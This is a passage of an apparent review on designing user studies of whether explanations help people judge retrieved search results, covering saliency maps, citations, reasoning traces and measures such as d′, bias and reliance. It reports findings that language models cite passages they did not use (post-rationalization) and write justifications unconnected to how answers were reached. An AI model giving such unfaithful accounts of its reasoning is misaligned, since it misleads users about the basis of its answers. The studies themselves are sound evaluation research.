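# Do explanations help people accept or reject machine-retrieved results? The design of controlled user studies

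## Judging a retrieved result, with and without an explanation

Search and matching systems return candidates, and a person often has to decide which of them to believe. Developers often attach an explanation to each candidate, such as a heat map over a photograph or the passage an answer came from, assuming it will help the person decide. Controlled user studies test this assumption by having one group judge results with explanations and another judge them without, then comparing how often and how quickly each group judges correctly. The work belongs partly to information retrieval and partly to explainable AI, the study of how to make AI systems' outputs understandable to people.

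Investigators of sex trafficking, for example, sometimes have a photograph of a victim in a hotel room, which ties the victim to a place (*TraffickCam*, 2019). TraffickCam is a search engine for identifying the hotel. An analyst submits the photograph, a neural network compares it with a large database of hotel images, and the search engine returns the most similar ones, ranked by similarity. The analyst must then decide which of them show the same hotel.

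The submitted photograph is the query. The images that come back, sorted by computed similarity, form the ranked list, and each image on the list is a retrieved result. (In other systems the result is a document, or an answer extracted from one.) The ground truth is whether the result really is what the query asked for, here whether the two photographs come from one hotel. Researchers know it because they pick queries with a known answer. The analyst in a live case does not, and can only accept the result or reject it. That leaves four possible outcomes:

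| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Right result** (same hotel) | Correct acceptance | False rejection: the analyst loses a real lead |
| **Wrong result** (another hotel) | False acceptance: the investigation follows a wrong lead | Correct rejection |

An analyst can easily accept a wrong match or reject a correct one. *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) shows two rooms that look alike until one compares the lamps and headboards, and two photographs from one hotel that look quite different although the lamp, headboard and desk chair match. A high rank therefore does not establish a match, because the system measures how similar the images are, while the analyst must decide whether they show the same hotel.

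### How the explanations are made

For image matches the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heat map over the image marking the regions that most affected the system's output. Dong, Collins and Hoogs (2019), in *Explainability for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, make one by covering parts of the picture. Their retrieval system turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and treats two images as similar when the distance between their features is small. Start with the distance D between the query Q and a retrieved image A. Black out a small square of A, compute its features again, and measure the new distance D′. If the distance has grown, the square contained something that made the two images alike, and the amount of growth is the square's importance. Then slide the square along and repeat until it has passed over the whole image. The squares overlap, so each pixel receives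 the average importance of all the squares that covered it. Written for a single pixel p, the formula is

$$S(p) = \frac{1}{|M_p|}\sum_{i \in M_p} \max(D'_i - D,\ 0)$$

$$D = d\big(f(Q), f(A)\big), \qquad D'_i = d\big(f(Q), f(A \odot m_i)\big)$$

where f is the network that computes the features, d is the distance measure, mᵢ is a mask that sets square i to zero and leaves the other pixels alone, ⊙ is multiplication pixel by pixel, and Mₚ is the set of squares that cover p. Dong and colleagues used squares of 20 by 20 pixels and moved them 4 pixels at a time, so 25 different squares cover any pixel away from the edges. An image 224 pixels wide and high would need 52 × 52 = 2,704 runs of the network.

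In a hypothetical example, the distance between two images is 0.40 and rises to 0.55 when the headboard is covered, so the headboard scores 0.15. Covering the lamp instead lowers the distance to 0.35, because the lamps in the two rooms differ and the mismatch had been increasing the distance. The formula replaces this negative difference with zero, so the lamp looks the same on the map as a bare wall. The map therefore shows the evidence for a match but not the evidence against it, which seems a real drawback for someone whose job includes rejecting wrong matches.

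Instead of covering squares of the image, *InfoCIR* (2026), which presents a tool for searching images with a picture and words together, computes its maps from gradients. It works backwards through the network to find how strongly each region and each word influenced the similarity score. Both kinds of map show something about how the system computed its score, but not whether it had good grounds for the result. In one of Wazzan and colleagues' examples, the heat map highlights the bed scarves in two rooms. The scarves did drive the similarity score, but the rooms are in different hotels, and the stripes on the scarves differ, as do the lamps outside the highlighted region. In another pair, which does come from the same hotel, the same artwork hangs in both rooms, but the system did not use it.

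People can misread an accurate map, too. In a small trial, Dong and colleagues gave crowd workers twelve search tasks, each with a target object, and had them mark retrieved images as relevant or not so that the system could re-rank its list. Search accuracy was higher with the maps on six tasks and lower on most of the others. The researchers guess that, where accuracy fell, workers rejected images that contained the target because the map highlighted a different part of the image. This is little more than a hypothesis, since the trial had only three workers per task in each condition, but if it is correct, the explanations themselves caused false rejections.

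In text retrieval, highlighted sentences play a role similar to that of a saliency map. Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand (2021), in *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking*, build the highlighting into the ranking. A first model, the selector, scores every sentence in a document for its relevance to the query. The system keeps the k best sentences (20, for instance), and a second model, the ranker, scores the document from those alone. For the query "how long to hold bow in yoga", the reader sees the few sentences about holding poses in an article on Bikram yoga, and the ranker used only those sentences to score the article. The highlights therefore show what went into the score, but not how the ranker weighed one sentence against another. Highlights that a separate method adds after the ranking are not guaranteed to show what the score was based on. Such highlights are often based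 on attention weights, and Leonhardt and colleagues cite studies in which a model's predictions were equally accurate after the words with the highest weights were removed.

Language models can also write highlights, which look much the same on the screen. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) gave a model eight worked examples and asked it to repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then to answer with matching tags around the parts that rely on those facts. The interface shows the tags as colours. The tags probably influence the answer, since models answered more accurately when they wrote them. But the model generates the tags just as it generates the rest of the answer, and nothing in the procedure forces the answer to depend on the highlighted facts.

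In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever finds source passages relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations in the text. Readers naturally take a citation to mean that the statement came from the cited document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the document causally influenced the statement, whereas correctness requires only that the document support it. A model may write an answer it learned in training and then cite whichever passage fits. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) named this post-rationalization.

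Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether a model's citations show which passages it used. The model answered questions from five passages, with one citation per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of sentences on three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from web pages. These rates come from altered passages and a small model (7 billion parameters), so they are only indirect evidence of how many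 citations in everyday answers are unfaithful. They do establish that a citation may not show what the model used, and that a reader can't tell from the citation whether it does. This may matter less for the reader's decision, because if the cited passage supports the answer, the reader can confirm the answer there whether or not the model used it.

A justification written by a language model can have no link to the computation that produced the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), DeepSeek R1 answered difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, then wrote a case for each answer being correct. V3 had not produced the answers, so its text could only argue for them and could not record how R1 reached them. Half of the answers that participants saw were wrong, and in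 this condition the wrong answers came with a supporting case just as the right ones did.

Palod and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning traces, the text that models like R1 produce before they answer, are not a faithful record of the model's computation, even though they look like one. They also cite evidence that a trace can lead to a correct answer without making sense to a reader. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the trace, which is one step further from the computation.

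### Liking, predicting and judging

Of these explanations, the one that reports the computation most truthfully may not be the most useful to a person who has to accept or reject a result. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) gives the example of a film recommended with the note "It is a funny comedy". The system may have picked the film because people with similar tastes liked it. The note would then reveal nothing about the process, but it may still help someone choose well. The value of an explanation depends on the question one asks about it, and researchers have asked three such questions in user studies.

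A user study can measure whether people like an explanation, meaning whether they find it helpful, prefer it or feel satisfied. It can also measure whether the explanation helps them predict the system. In *Why do These Match?* (2019), participants saw three images and guessed which of two the system had judged closer to the third. The correct answer was the system's choice, even if the system was wrong. Finally, a study can measure whether people judge results better with the explanation than without it, in which case the correct answer is the ground truth. An analyst could correctly predict that the system will match two hotel rooms on their bed scarves and still not know whether the rooms are in the same hotel.

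In the guessing game on images of outfits, participants' ratings of helpfulness did not match their accuracy. Everyone who saw saliency maps alone called them helpful, but they guessed correctly 56.7% of the time, when chance was 50%. Among participants who saw the maps plus words naming attributes of the image, 55.6% found the explanation helpful, and accuracy was 70.0%.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, compared all three questions using one set of materials. Participants looked at photographs of meals while a simulated AI decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The explanation was either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision and were right 64% of the time with either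 explanation. In the second, people made the decision themselves after seeing the AI's recommendation, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation. Of these 65, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, but when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the similar plates. When the AI was right, there was no significant difference.

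Going by people's preferences, a designer would have chosen the ingredient lists, but the prediction test showed no difference between those and the similar plates. Preferences also differed between the experiments, as most people in the prediction experiment favoured the similar plates. Judging meals with a simulated AI differs from using a real search system, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

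Later work supports this. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with placebic ones, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. People performed better with the actionable explanations but were equally satisfied with both. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), summarizing earlier research, also treats trust, understanding, usefulness and performance as related but not interchangeable. Evidence about whether people like explanations or can predict what a system will do can therefore suggest what to test, but it can't show whether explanations help people judge a retrieved result.

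That question developed in research on recommender systems. Tintarev and Masthoff listed seven possible aims for explanations: transparency, scrutability (letting users tell the system it is wrong), trust, effectiveness, persuasiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness means helping users make good decisions, and efficiency means helping them decide faster. These aims can conflict. An explanation that persuades people to accept everything is ineffective whenever the system errs, and one that raises trust may lead to over-trust. To measure effectiveness, Tintarev and Masthoff had people rate a film from its explanation, watch it, and rate it again. A smaller gap between the two ratings meant a more effective explanation. Explanations tailored to the user's tastes were less effective, though they may have made users more satisfied.

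Search allows a cleaner test than recommendation, because a search result can often be checked against a fact, while a recommendation can be checked only against the user's own later opinion. In *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries*, Rahimi, Kim and colleagues (2021) applied the two aims to document search and asked whether a short phrase beside each result helped people find the relevant document faster or more accurately. In *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval*, Vasu, Hu and colleagues (2021) argued for "utility-based evaluation" of image search, which measures how well people do a task with and without explanations and treats the difference as the value of the explanation. Their own large experiment found a modest gain, but it counted how many target images the person and the system found together, so it captures single accept or reject decisions only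 indirectly.

Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, interviewed 12 people without a technical background and found that they mostly wanted explanations for complex or critical tasks, such as medical searches. Some had trouble understanding what an explanation of a search result would be. Twelve interviews can't establish how common this preference is, or whether explanations improve people's judgments. Matching hotel rooms in a trafficking case is surely both complex and critical, yet Wazzan and colleagues compared performance on that task with and without the heat maps and detected no gain in accuracy.

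## Accuracy: accepting right results and rejecting wrong ones

Accuracy in these experiments usually means the share of judgments that match the ground truth, counting both correct acceptances and correct rejections. Researchers also often report the acceptance rate, the share of results that people accept. Neither measure can show on its own whether an explanation helps people tell right results from wrong ones.

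The acceptance rate doesn't show which results people accept. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person who accepts seven. The acceptance rate is 70% whichever seven the person accepts. If they accept the seven right ones, they have judged all ten correctly. If they accept all three wrong ones and four right ones, they have judged only four correctly. Someone who picked seven at random would average 5.8 correct judgments.

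Accuracy has a less obvious problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people without an explanation accept 69% of right results and 31% of wrong ones. An explanation then makes them readier to accept anything, and the figures rise to 84% and 50%. Here are the correct judgments per 1,000 results for a good system and a poor one:

| | 900 results right, 100 wrong | 400 results right, 600 wrong |
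|---|---|---|
| **Without explanation** | 621 accepted + 69 rejected = 690 | 276 accepted + 414 rejected = 690 |
| **With explanation** | 756 accepted + 50 rejected = 806 | 336 accepted + 300 rejected = 636 |

People respond to the explanation in exactly the same way with both systems, but their accuracy rises from 69% to 81% with the good system and falls from 69% to 64% with the poor one. The systems differ only in their error share, the proportion of results that are wrong, which researchers choose in most experiments. The explanation does help people who use the good system, but a notice that the system is right nine times in ten might have helped them just as much.

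### Sensitivity and acceptance bias

A better analysis treats right and wrong results separately. The hit rate H is the share of right results that people accept, and the false acceptance rate F is the share of wrong results that they accept. The false rejection rate is 1 − H. Changing the mix of right and wrong results does not in itself change H or F, though people may behave differently when errors are common.

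Some studies report precision and recall instead. In search research these normally describe the system's list, but here they describe the person's acceptances. Recall is the same as H. Precision is the share of accepted results that are right, and it does depend on the error share e:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-e)\,H}{(1-e)\,H + e\,F}$$

H and F often rise together, as in the invented example, which makes it hard to see by eye whether people have become better judges. Signal detection theory, which describes how people or instruments pick out a signal from noise, can separate better judgment from a greater willingness to accept results. It assumes that every result gives the person some impression of how good a match it is. Right results give stronger impressions on average than wrong ones, but the two kinds overlap. In the standard model, both follow normal curves of equal width, and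 the person accepts any result whose impression exceeds a threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the person cannot tell right results from wrong ones. Acceptance bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves.

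$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function z converts a share into the point on the normal curve below which that share lies, measured in standard deviations from the average. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A negative c means people generally lean towards accepting results, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them. In the invented example, adding the explanation leaves d′ at 1.0 but lowers c from 0 to −0.5, which means the explanation made people more willing to accept results but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

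A lower threshold is sometimes the right response. If a false acceptance costs K_FA and a false rejection costs K_FR, the bias with the lowest expected cost is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln \frac{e\,K_{FA}}{(1-e)\,K_{FR}}$$

When both kinds of error are equally harmful and half the results are wrong, c* is 0. If only 10% are wrong and d′ = 1, c* is −2.2, which means accepting nearly everything. If a false acceptance is also nine times as harmful as a false rejection, c* returns to 0. So the best bias depends on where and for what people use the system. Higher sensitivity is better in all these cases, because at any given c it raises H and lowers F.

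Research on recommender systems made a similar distinction in 2005, when Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney separated explanations that promote an item from explanations that help people judge how much they will like it. They compared people's ratings from before and after they knew the item, as Tintarev and Masthoff later did with films. If the first rating is higher on average, the explanation oversells the items. An average gap of zero does not establish that people can judge the items, because they may overrate half of them and underrate the other half by as much. The average gap roughly corresponds to c, and how closely the two ratings agree item by item corresponds to d′.

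When each person judges only a few results, some people may accept every right one. Their H is then 1, and z(1) is infinite, so d′ cannot be computed. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people guessed whether their teammates were AI, uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of results. Four acceptances out of four then count as 4.5/5, or 90%. With four right and four wrong results per person, the corrected d′ cannot exceed about 2.6. Researchers can instead pool everyone's judgments before computing the rates, but this mixes people with different thresholds and usually lowers d′ somewhat.

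### A worked example: five ways to present an answer

The exam-problem study by Palod and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure can matter. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems, and assigned 25 to each of five conditions. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided justification, or a two-sided explanation that argued for and against the answer. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 per correct judgment on top of a $3 fee.

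The paper reports precision P and recall for each condition. Because half the answers were wrong, the false acceptance rate follows as F = H(1 − P)/P. For the answer alone, that is 0.609 × 0.467/0.533 = 0.534, and d′ and c follow from H and F:

| Condition | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.4% | 0.19 | −0.18 | 53.8% |
| Summary of trace | 64.6% | 52.0% | 0.32 | −0.21 | 56.2% |
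| One-sided justification | 75.0% | 58.5% | 0.46 | −0.44 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 60.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.3% | 0.57 | −0.42 | 60.4% |

(The paper also gives false acceptance rates directly. They differ from these by about a point at most, and they leave the order of the d′ values unchanged.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the traces and one-sided justifications only persuaded. The table supports half of this. People who saw traces were more willing to accept answers than people who saw both sides, but the two groups told right from wrong about equally well. Palod and colleagues also report that only the two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than the answer alone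 did. But the paper's own direct figures show the same for the summary. People who saw it accepted 66.0% of right answers, against 60.4% with the answer alone, and 51.0% of wrong ones, against 54.2%.

The difference in bias would still matter in practice. The trace and the two-sided explanation have the same accuracy here because half the answers were wrong. If people kept the same H and F while 90% of answers were right, accuracy would be about 73% with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation. If 40% were right, it would be about 57% and 59%. People probably wouldn't keep exactly the same rates, so these figures are only illustrative.

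Each rate is based on only about 100 judgments. The 95% interval for false acceptance is 44.2% to 63.8% with the answer alone and 37.2% to 56.8% with both sides. At this sample size, a difference between two values of d′ has a margin of error of roughly 0.5, and the largest difference in the table is 0.38. For c, the margin is about 0.25 and the largest difference is 0.26. That is borderline at best, because each person made eight judgments, which are not independent, so the true margins are probably wider. In the paper's regression, accuracy is higher with both sides than with the answer alone (p = .032), but the interval for the raw difference of 7.3 points is −2.6 to 17.0. The study is therefore weak evidence that any of the explanations improved discrimination, and it gives no reason to rank the two-sided explanation above the trace on discrimination.

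The averages may also hide opposite effects. Before each answer, participants stated whether they knew the solution. Those who did were 80.0% accurate with the answer alone and 61.5% with both sides, perhaps because the objections made them doubt what they knew. Those who thought they could solve the problem given time were 47.4% accurate with the answer alone and 64.0% with both sides. Both groups are small, especially the first, so this is more a reason to record prior knowledge than a finding.

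People's ratings of helpfulness were again a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated the one-sided justification helpful 83.0% of the time and the trace 56.5%. When they rated a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time.

The paper's headline measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% with the answer alone and 40.9% with both sides. Despite its name it measures behaviour, not attitude, and it is simply 1 minus precision:

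$$\text{false trust} = \frac{e\,F}{e\,F + (1-e)\,H}$$

False trust is easy to confuse with F. F is the share of wrong answers that people accept, while false trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which depends on the error share, e. For a person who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, H equals F and false trust equals e, so the chance level in this study was 50%. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as the answer-only group, false trust would be 9% with a tenth of the answers wrong and 57% with six tenths wrong. False trust therefore can't be used to compare studies with different error shares. It also ignores false rejections, so a person who accepts one answer that is clearly right and rejects everything else scores zero. Someone who has to act on accepted results wants to know how many of them are wrong, but needs the figure for the error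 share found in real use.

### Answering before and after seeing the output

H and F describe final judgments. When someone's final answer matches the system's wrong answer, they may have adopted it from the system or already believed it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this difference matters, especially for ethical reasons, and that researchers can see it only if people answer both before and after seeing the system's output.

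These studies keep only the cases in which the person's first answer and the system's output differ and one of the two is right. When the two agree from the start and the answer stays the same, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgment. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes two measures based on these cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and a right output in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and a wrong output in which the person kept the right answer.

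$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switched to right output}}{\text{first answer wrong, output right}} \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{kept right answer}}{\text{first answer right, output wrong}}$$

Suppose a person's first answer is wrong and the output is right in 20 cases, and the person switches to the output in 12 of them. In another 10 cases, the first answer is right and the output is wrong, and the person keeps the first answer in 7. RAIR is then 60% and RSR is 70%. RAIR and RSR are H and 1 − F calculated only from these disagreements, so the same formulas apply. They give d′ = z(0.6) + z(0.7), or about 0.78, and c of about 0.14, which indicates a slight tendency to reject outputs.

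Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of classifying the eight possible sequences:

| First answer | System's output | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
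| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
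| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view needs only the output and the final answer, so it also fits experiments without a first answer. Ten of the 22 studies use it, and another ten use the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two use the dominance view, which classifies all eight sequences by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed.

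The two views label some cases differently. Switching from a wrong answer to a right output is appropriate reliance under the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. If the person and the system were both wrong from the start, the case is over-reliance under the traditional view, even though the output may not have changed the person's answer. Readers therefore need to know which sequences a reported over-reliance figure includes.

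The denominator varies too. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis give a formula for over-reliance that divides the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of all initial disagreements, including those in which the output was right. Suppose people give in to wrong outputs 30% of the time. If 20 of 100 disagreements involve a wrong output, over-reliance is 6%, and if 60 do, it is 18%. False trust has the same problem. The two fractions that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines alongside relative reliance are forms of the acceptance rate and have its weakness, since neither involves correctness. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person went over to the system.

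The two relative measures can reveal readier acceptance that a single score would obscure. In a 200-participant experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance, according to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3 to 32.9% compared with explanations that listed features (99% interval). They also lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0 to 24.6% compared with no explanation (95% interval). The baselines differ and the intervals are very wide, but it looks more as if explanations made people readier to accept results than better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

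*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar experimental result. Adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it split its advice by type of input. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference. The effect of explanations on whether people followed advice also did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as an improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

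Asking participants for a first answer can change the behaviour under study. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on the answer they have just given, and that in many real settings nobody makes a decision before the system's output appears. Yet 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a first answer.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and rejected its answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means people strongly tended to reject the AI's answer. In the exam-problem study, where only people who claimed to know the solution answered first, c was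 negative in every condition, which means people tended to accept.

Anchoring can't explain all of that contrast. The tasks differ, and a person who disagrees with the output already has a reason to reject it, so looking only at disagreements would raise c even if asking for a first answer had no effect. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that randomly assigns whether people answer first.

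Looking only at disagreements also discards most of the data. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people disagreed with the AI when it was right in 21% of all cases and when it was wrong in 13%. At those rates, 200 judgments would leave about 42 for measuring relative AI reliance and 26 for relative self-reliance.

Relative self-reliance leaves out cases where the analyst and the search engine both start out wrong, and for retrieved results these may be the cases that matter most. Two hotel rooms with similar bed scarves can mislead both, and an explanation that exposed the mistake would be valuable. Asking for a first answer is also awkward in search. A person can answer a question before seeing what a system extracted from a document, but nobody can judge a candidate photograph before it appears. The analyst has to judge the pair of images first without the heat map, and so has already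 compared the rooms closely by the time it is shown. H and F over all results, with d′ and c computed from them, therefore seem the better main measures for search, with relative reliance a useful addition where people can sensibly answer first.

Researchers can also estimate switching without asking anyone to answer twice. For datasets with separate advised and unaided groups, Berger and colleagues compared the groups case by case. If 40% of the unaided group disagreed with the AI on a case and 28% of the advised group did, disagreement was 12 percentage points lower with advice. Dividing 12 by 40 gives an estimated acceptance rate of 30% for that case. The estimate captures only net movement, so people who moved away from the AI's answer cancel out others who moved towards it.

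Four of the ten datasets included explanations, in 16 conditions with 1,423 people. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in d′ or in people's readiness to accept, although one might expect explanations to increase both.

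## Speed: when a quicker decision is an improvement

An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged may still be worth having if it saves time. But people can decide faster either because the explanation gives them what they need sooner or because they check less, and decision time alone doesn't show which. Researchers therefore have to measure both time and errors, and carefully define what they are timing.

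### What counts as decision time

Decision time runs from when a person can start judging a result to when they accept or reject it. The starting point matters most when the explanation takes a while to read. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make judgments such as whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation of it. The explanation appeared word by word, and the clock started only once it was complete. At the average delay of about 0.06 seconds per word, this would leave out about 5 seconds for an 80-word explanation. Even without that time, people who saw the most persuasive explanations were much slower, and no style of explanation measurably improved accuracy. Users have to read an explanation to benefit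 from it, so decision time should normally include the reading.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) timed reading and evaluation separately. Their experiment tested clarifying questions, not explanations, but the task was similar. 180 people read an AI assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions, such as which apartment to take, and either accepted them unchanged or asked for changes. Half of the participants had first answered two questions about their preferences. They spent 55.0 seconds reading a recommendation and 60.4 seconds evaluating it, compared with 80.7 and 81.0 seconds in the other group. Timing only the evaluation would have missed more than half of the time saved. Evaluation time also included typing any request for changes, which people who accepted a recommendation didn't have to do, so some of the time saved in evaluation may reflect more acceptances.

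Researchers also have to choose whether to measure time per result or time per finished task. A heat map might add three seconds to each judgment and still shorten a search, if it leads the searcher to the right image after ten results instead of twenty. Time per task therefore suits open-ended searches, while time per result suits work in which someone must judge every item, such as checking a table of extracted facts.

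Whatever the unit, a few people take far longer than the rest. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants spent several minutes on a single decision. Suppose four people take 20, 25, 30 and 240 seconds. Their mean is 79 seconds, although three of them needed 30 or less. Researchers therefore often analyse the logarithm of each time. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, here 44 seconds, and the difference between two conditions becomes a ratio:

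$$\text{ratio} = \exp\!\big(\,\overline{\ln t}_{\text{with}} - \overline{\ln t}_{\text{without}}\,\big)$$

In Zheng and colleagues' data, the ratio of the ordinary mean reading times is 0.68, while the model fitted to the logarithms gives 0.77. A few very slow readers in the group without questions probably account for much of the difference. The logarithmic ratio describes a typical decision better, but the total hours for a large job depend on the ordinary mean, so it makes sense to report both.

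Taking logarithms can also change a conclusion. Suppose an explanation shortens easy decisions from 40 to 20 seconds and hard ones from 100 to 80. It saves 20 seconds on each, but on a logarithmic scale it looks more useful for the easy decisions, because it halves their time and cuts the time for hard ones by only a fifth. Lo and Andrews (2015), in *To transform or not to transform*, warn about this problem and recommend statistical models that handle skewed times without transforming them.

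### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

People can usually decide faster if they are willing to make more mistakes. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces research on this trade-off in choices back to 1911, when an experimenter named Henmon had people judge which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took. The leading account today is that a person gathers evidence bit by bit and decides when the total reaches a threshold. In the simplest version, evidence arrives at an average rate v with random noise s, and the person decides when the total reaches a in favour of the correct answer or a in favour of the wrong one. Then

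$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av/s^2}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right)$$

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. With a, v and s all equal to 1, accuracy is 88%. Halving the threshold makes decisions 70% shorter but lowers accuracy to 73%. Doubling the rate of evidence makes them 37% shorter and raises accuracy to 98%. A helpful explanation speeds up the evidence. One that merely reassures people lowers the threshold, or starts them off closer to accepting, so that they need little more evidence to accept and a lot to reject. Psychologists developed this model mainly for quick perceptual choices, so it is only a rough picture of someone checking a document.

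Average times therefore depend on how cautious people choose to be as well as on the material they see. Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022) point out in *Same same but different* that if caution differs between conditions, a difference in time or accuracy can be impossible to interpret clearly. Heitz proposes controlling caution directly, for instance with deadlines, and comparing accuracy across a range of speeds.

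Time pressure can make people rely more on a system's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people assessed pathology cases with AI advice, and time pressure increased the average weight they gave the advice from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = .017). But extra time doesn't guarantee better checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deliberated longer but tended to give in to wrong recommendations more often.

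Many studies average the times for correct judgments only, partly to exclude people who clicked at random. But wrong judgments can be faster or slower than correct ones, so leaving them out can change the comparison. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), people judging portraits on their phones took 0.53 seconds longer over real portraits than over AI-generated ones when they were right, but 0.19 seconds less when they were wrong. For retrieved results, correct-only times also leave out every quick acceptance of a wrong result, which is the behaviour most likely to make an inefficient explanation look efficient.

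### Checking extracted facts in three ways

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) directly compared time and error detection in a task where people checked facts that a language model had extracted from articles. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 answers, five from each of three popular science articles about threatened animals, without having read the articles beforehand. The answers covered the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers produced these by asking the same model for plausible but incorrect answers, then edited them to match the correct ones in format and detail.

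Participants were randomly split into three groups of 54, each with different material for checking. One group had the whole article, which they could scroll and search. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to BM25, a standard keyword-based ranking method. The last group saw an explanation by a language model that was given the article. These last two groups could not open the article.

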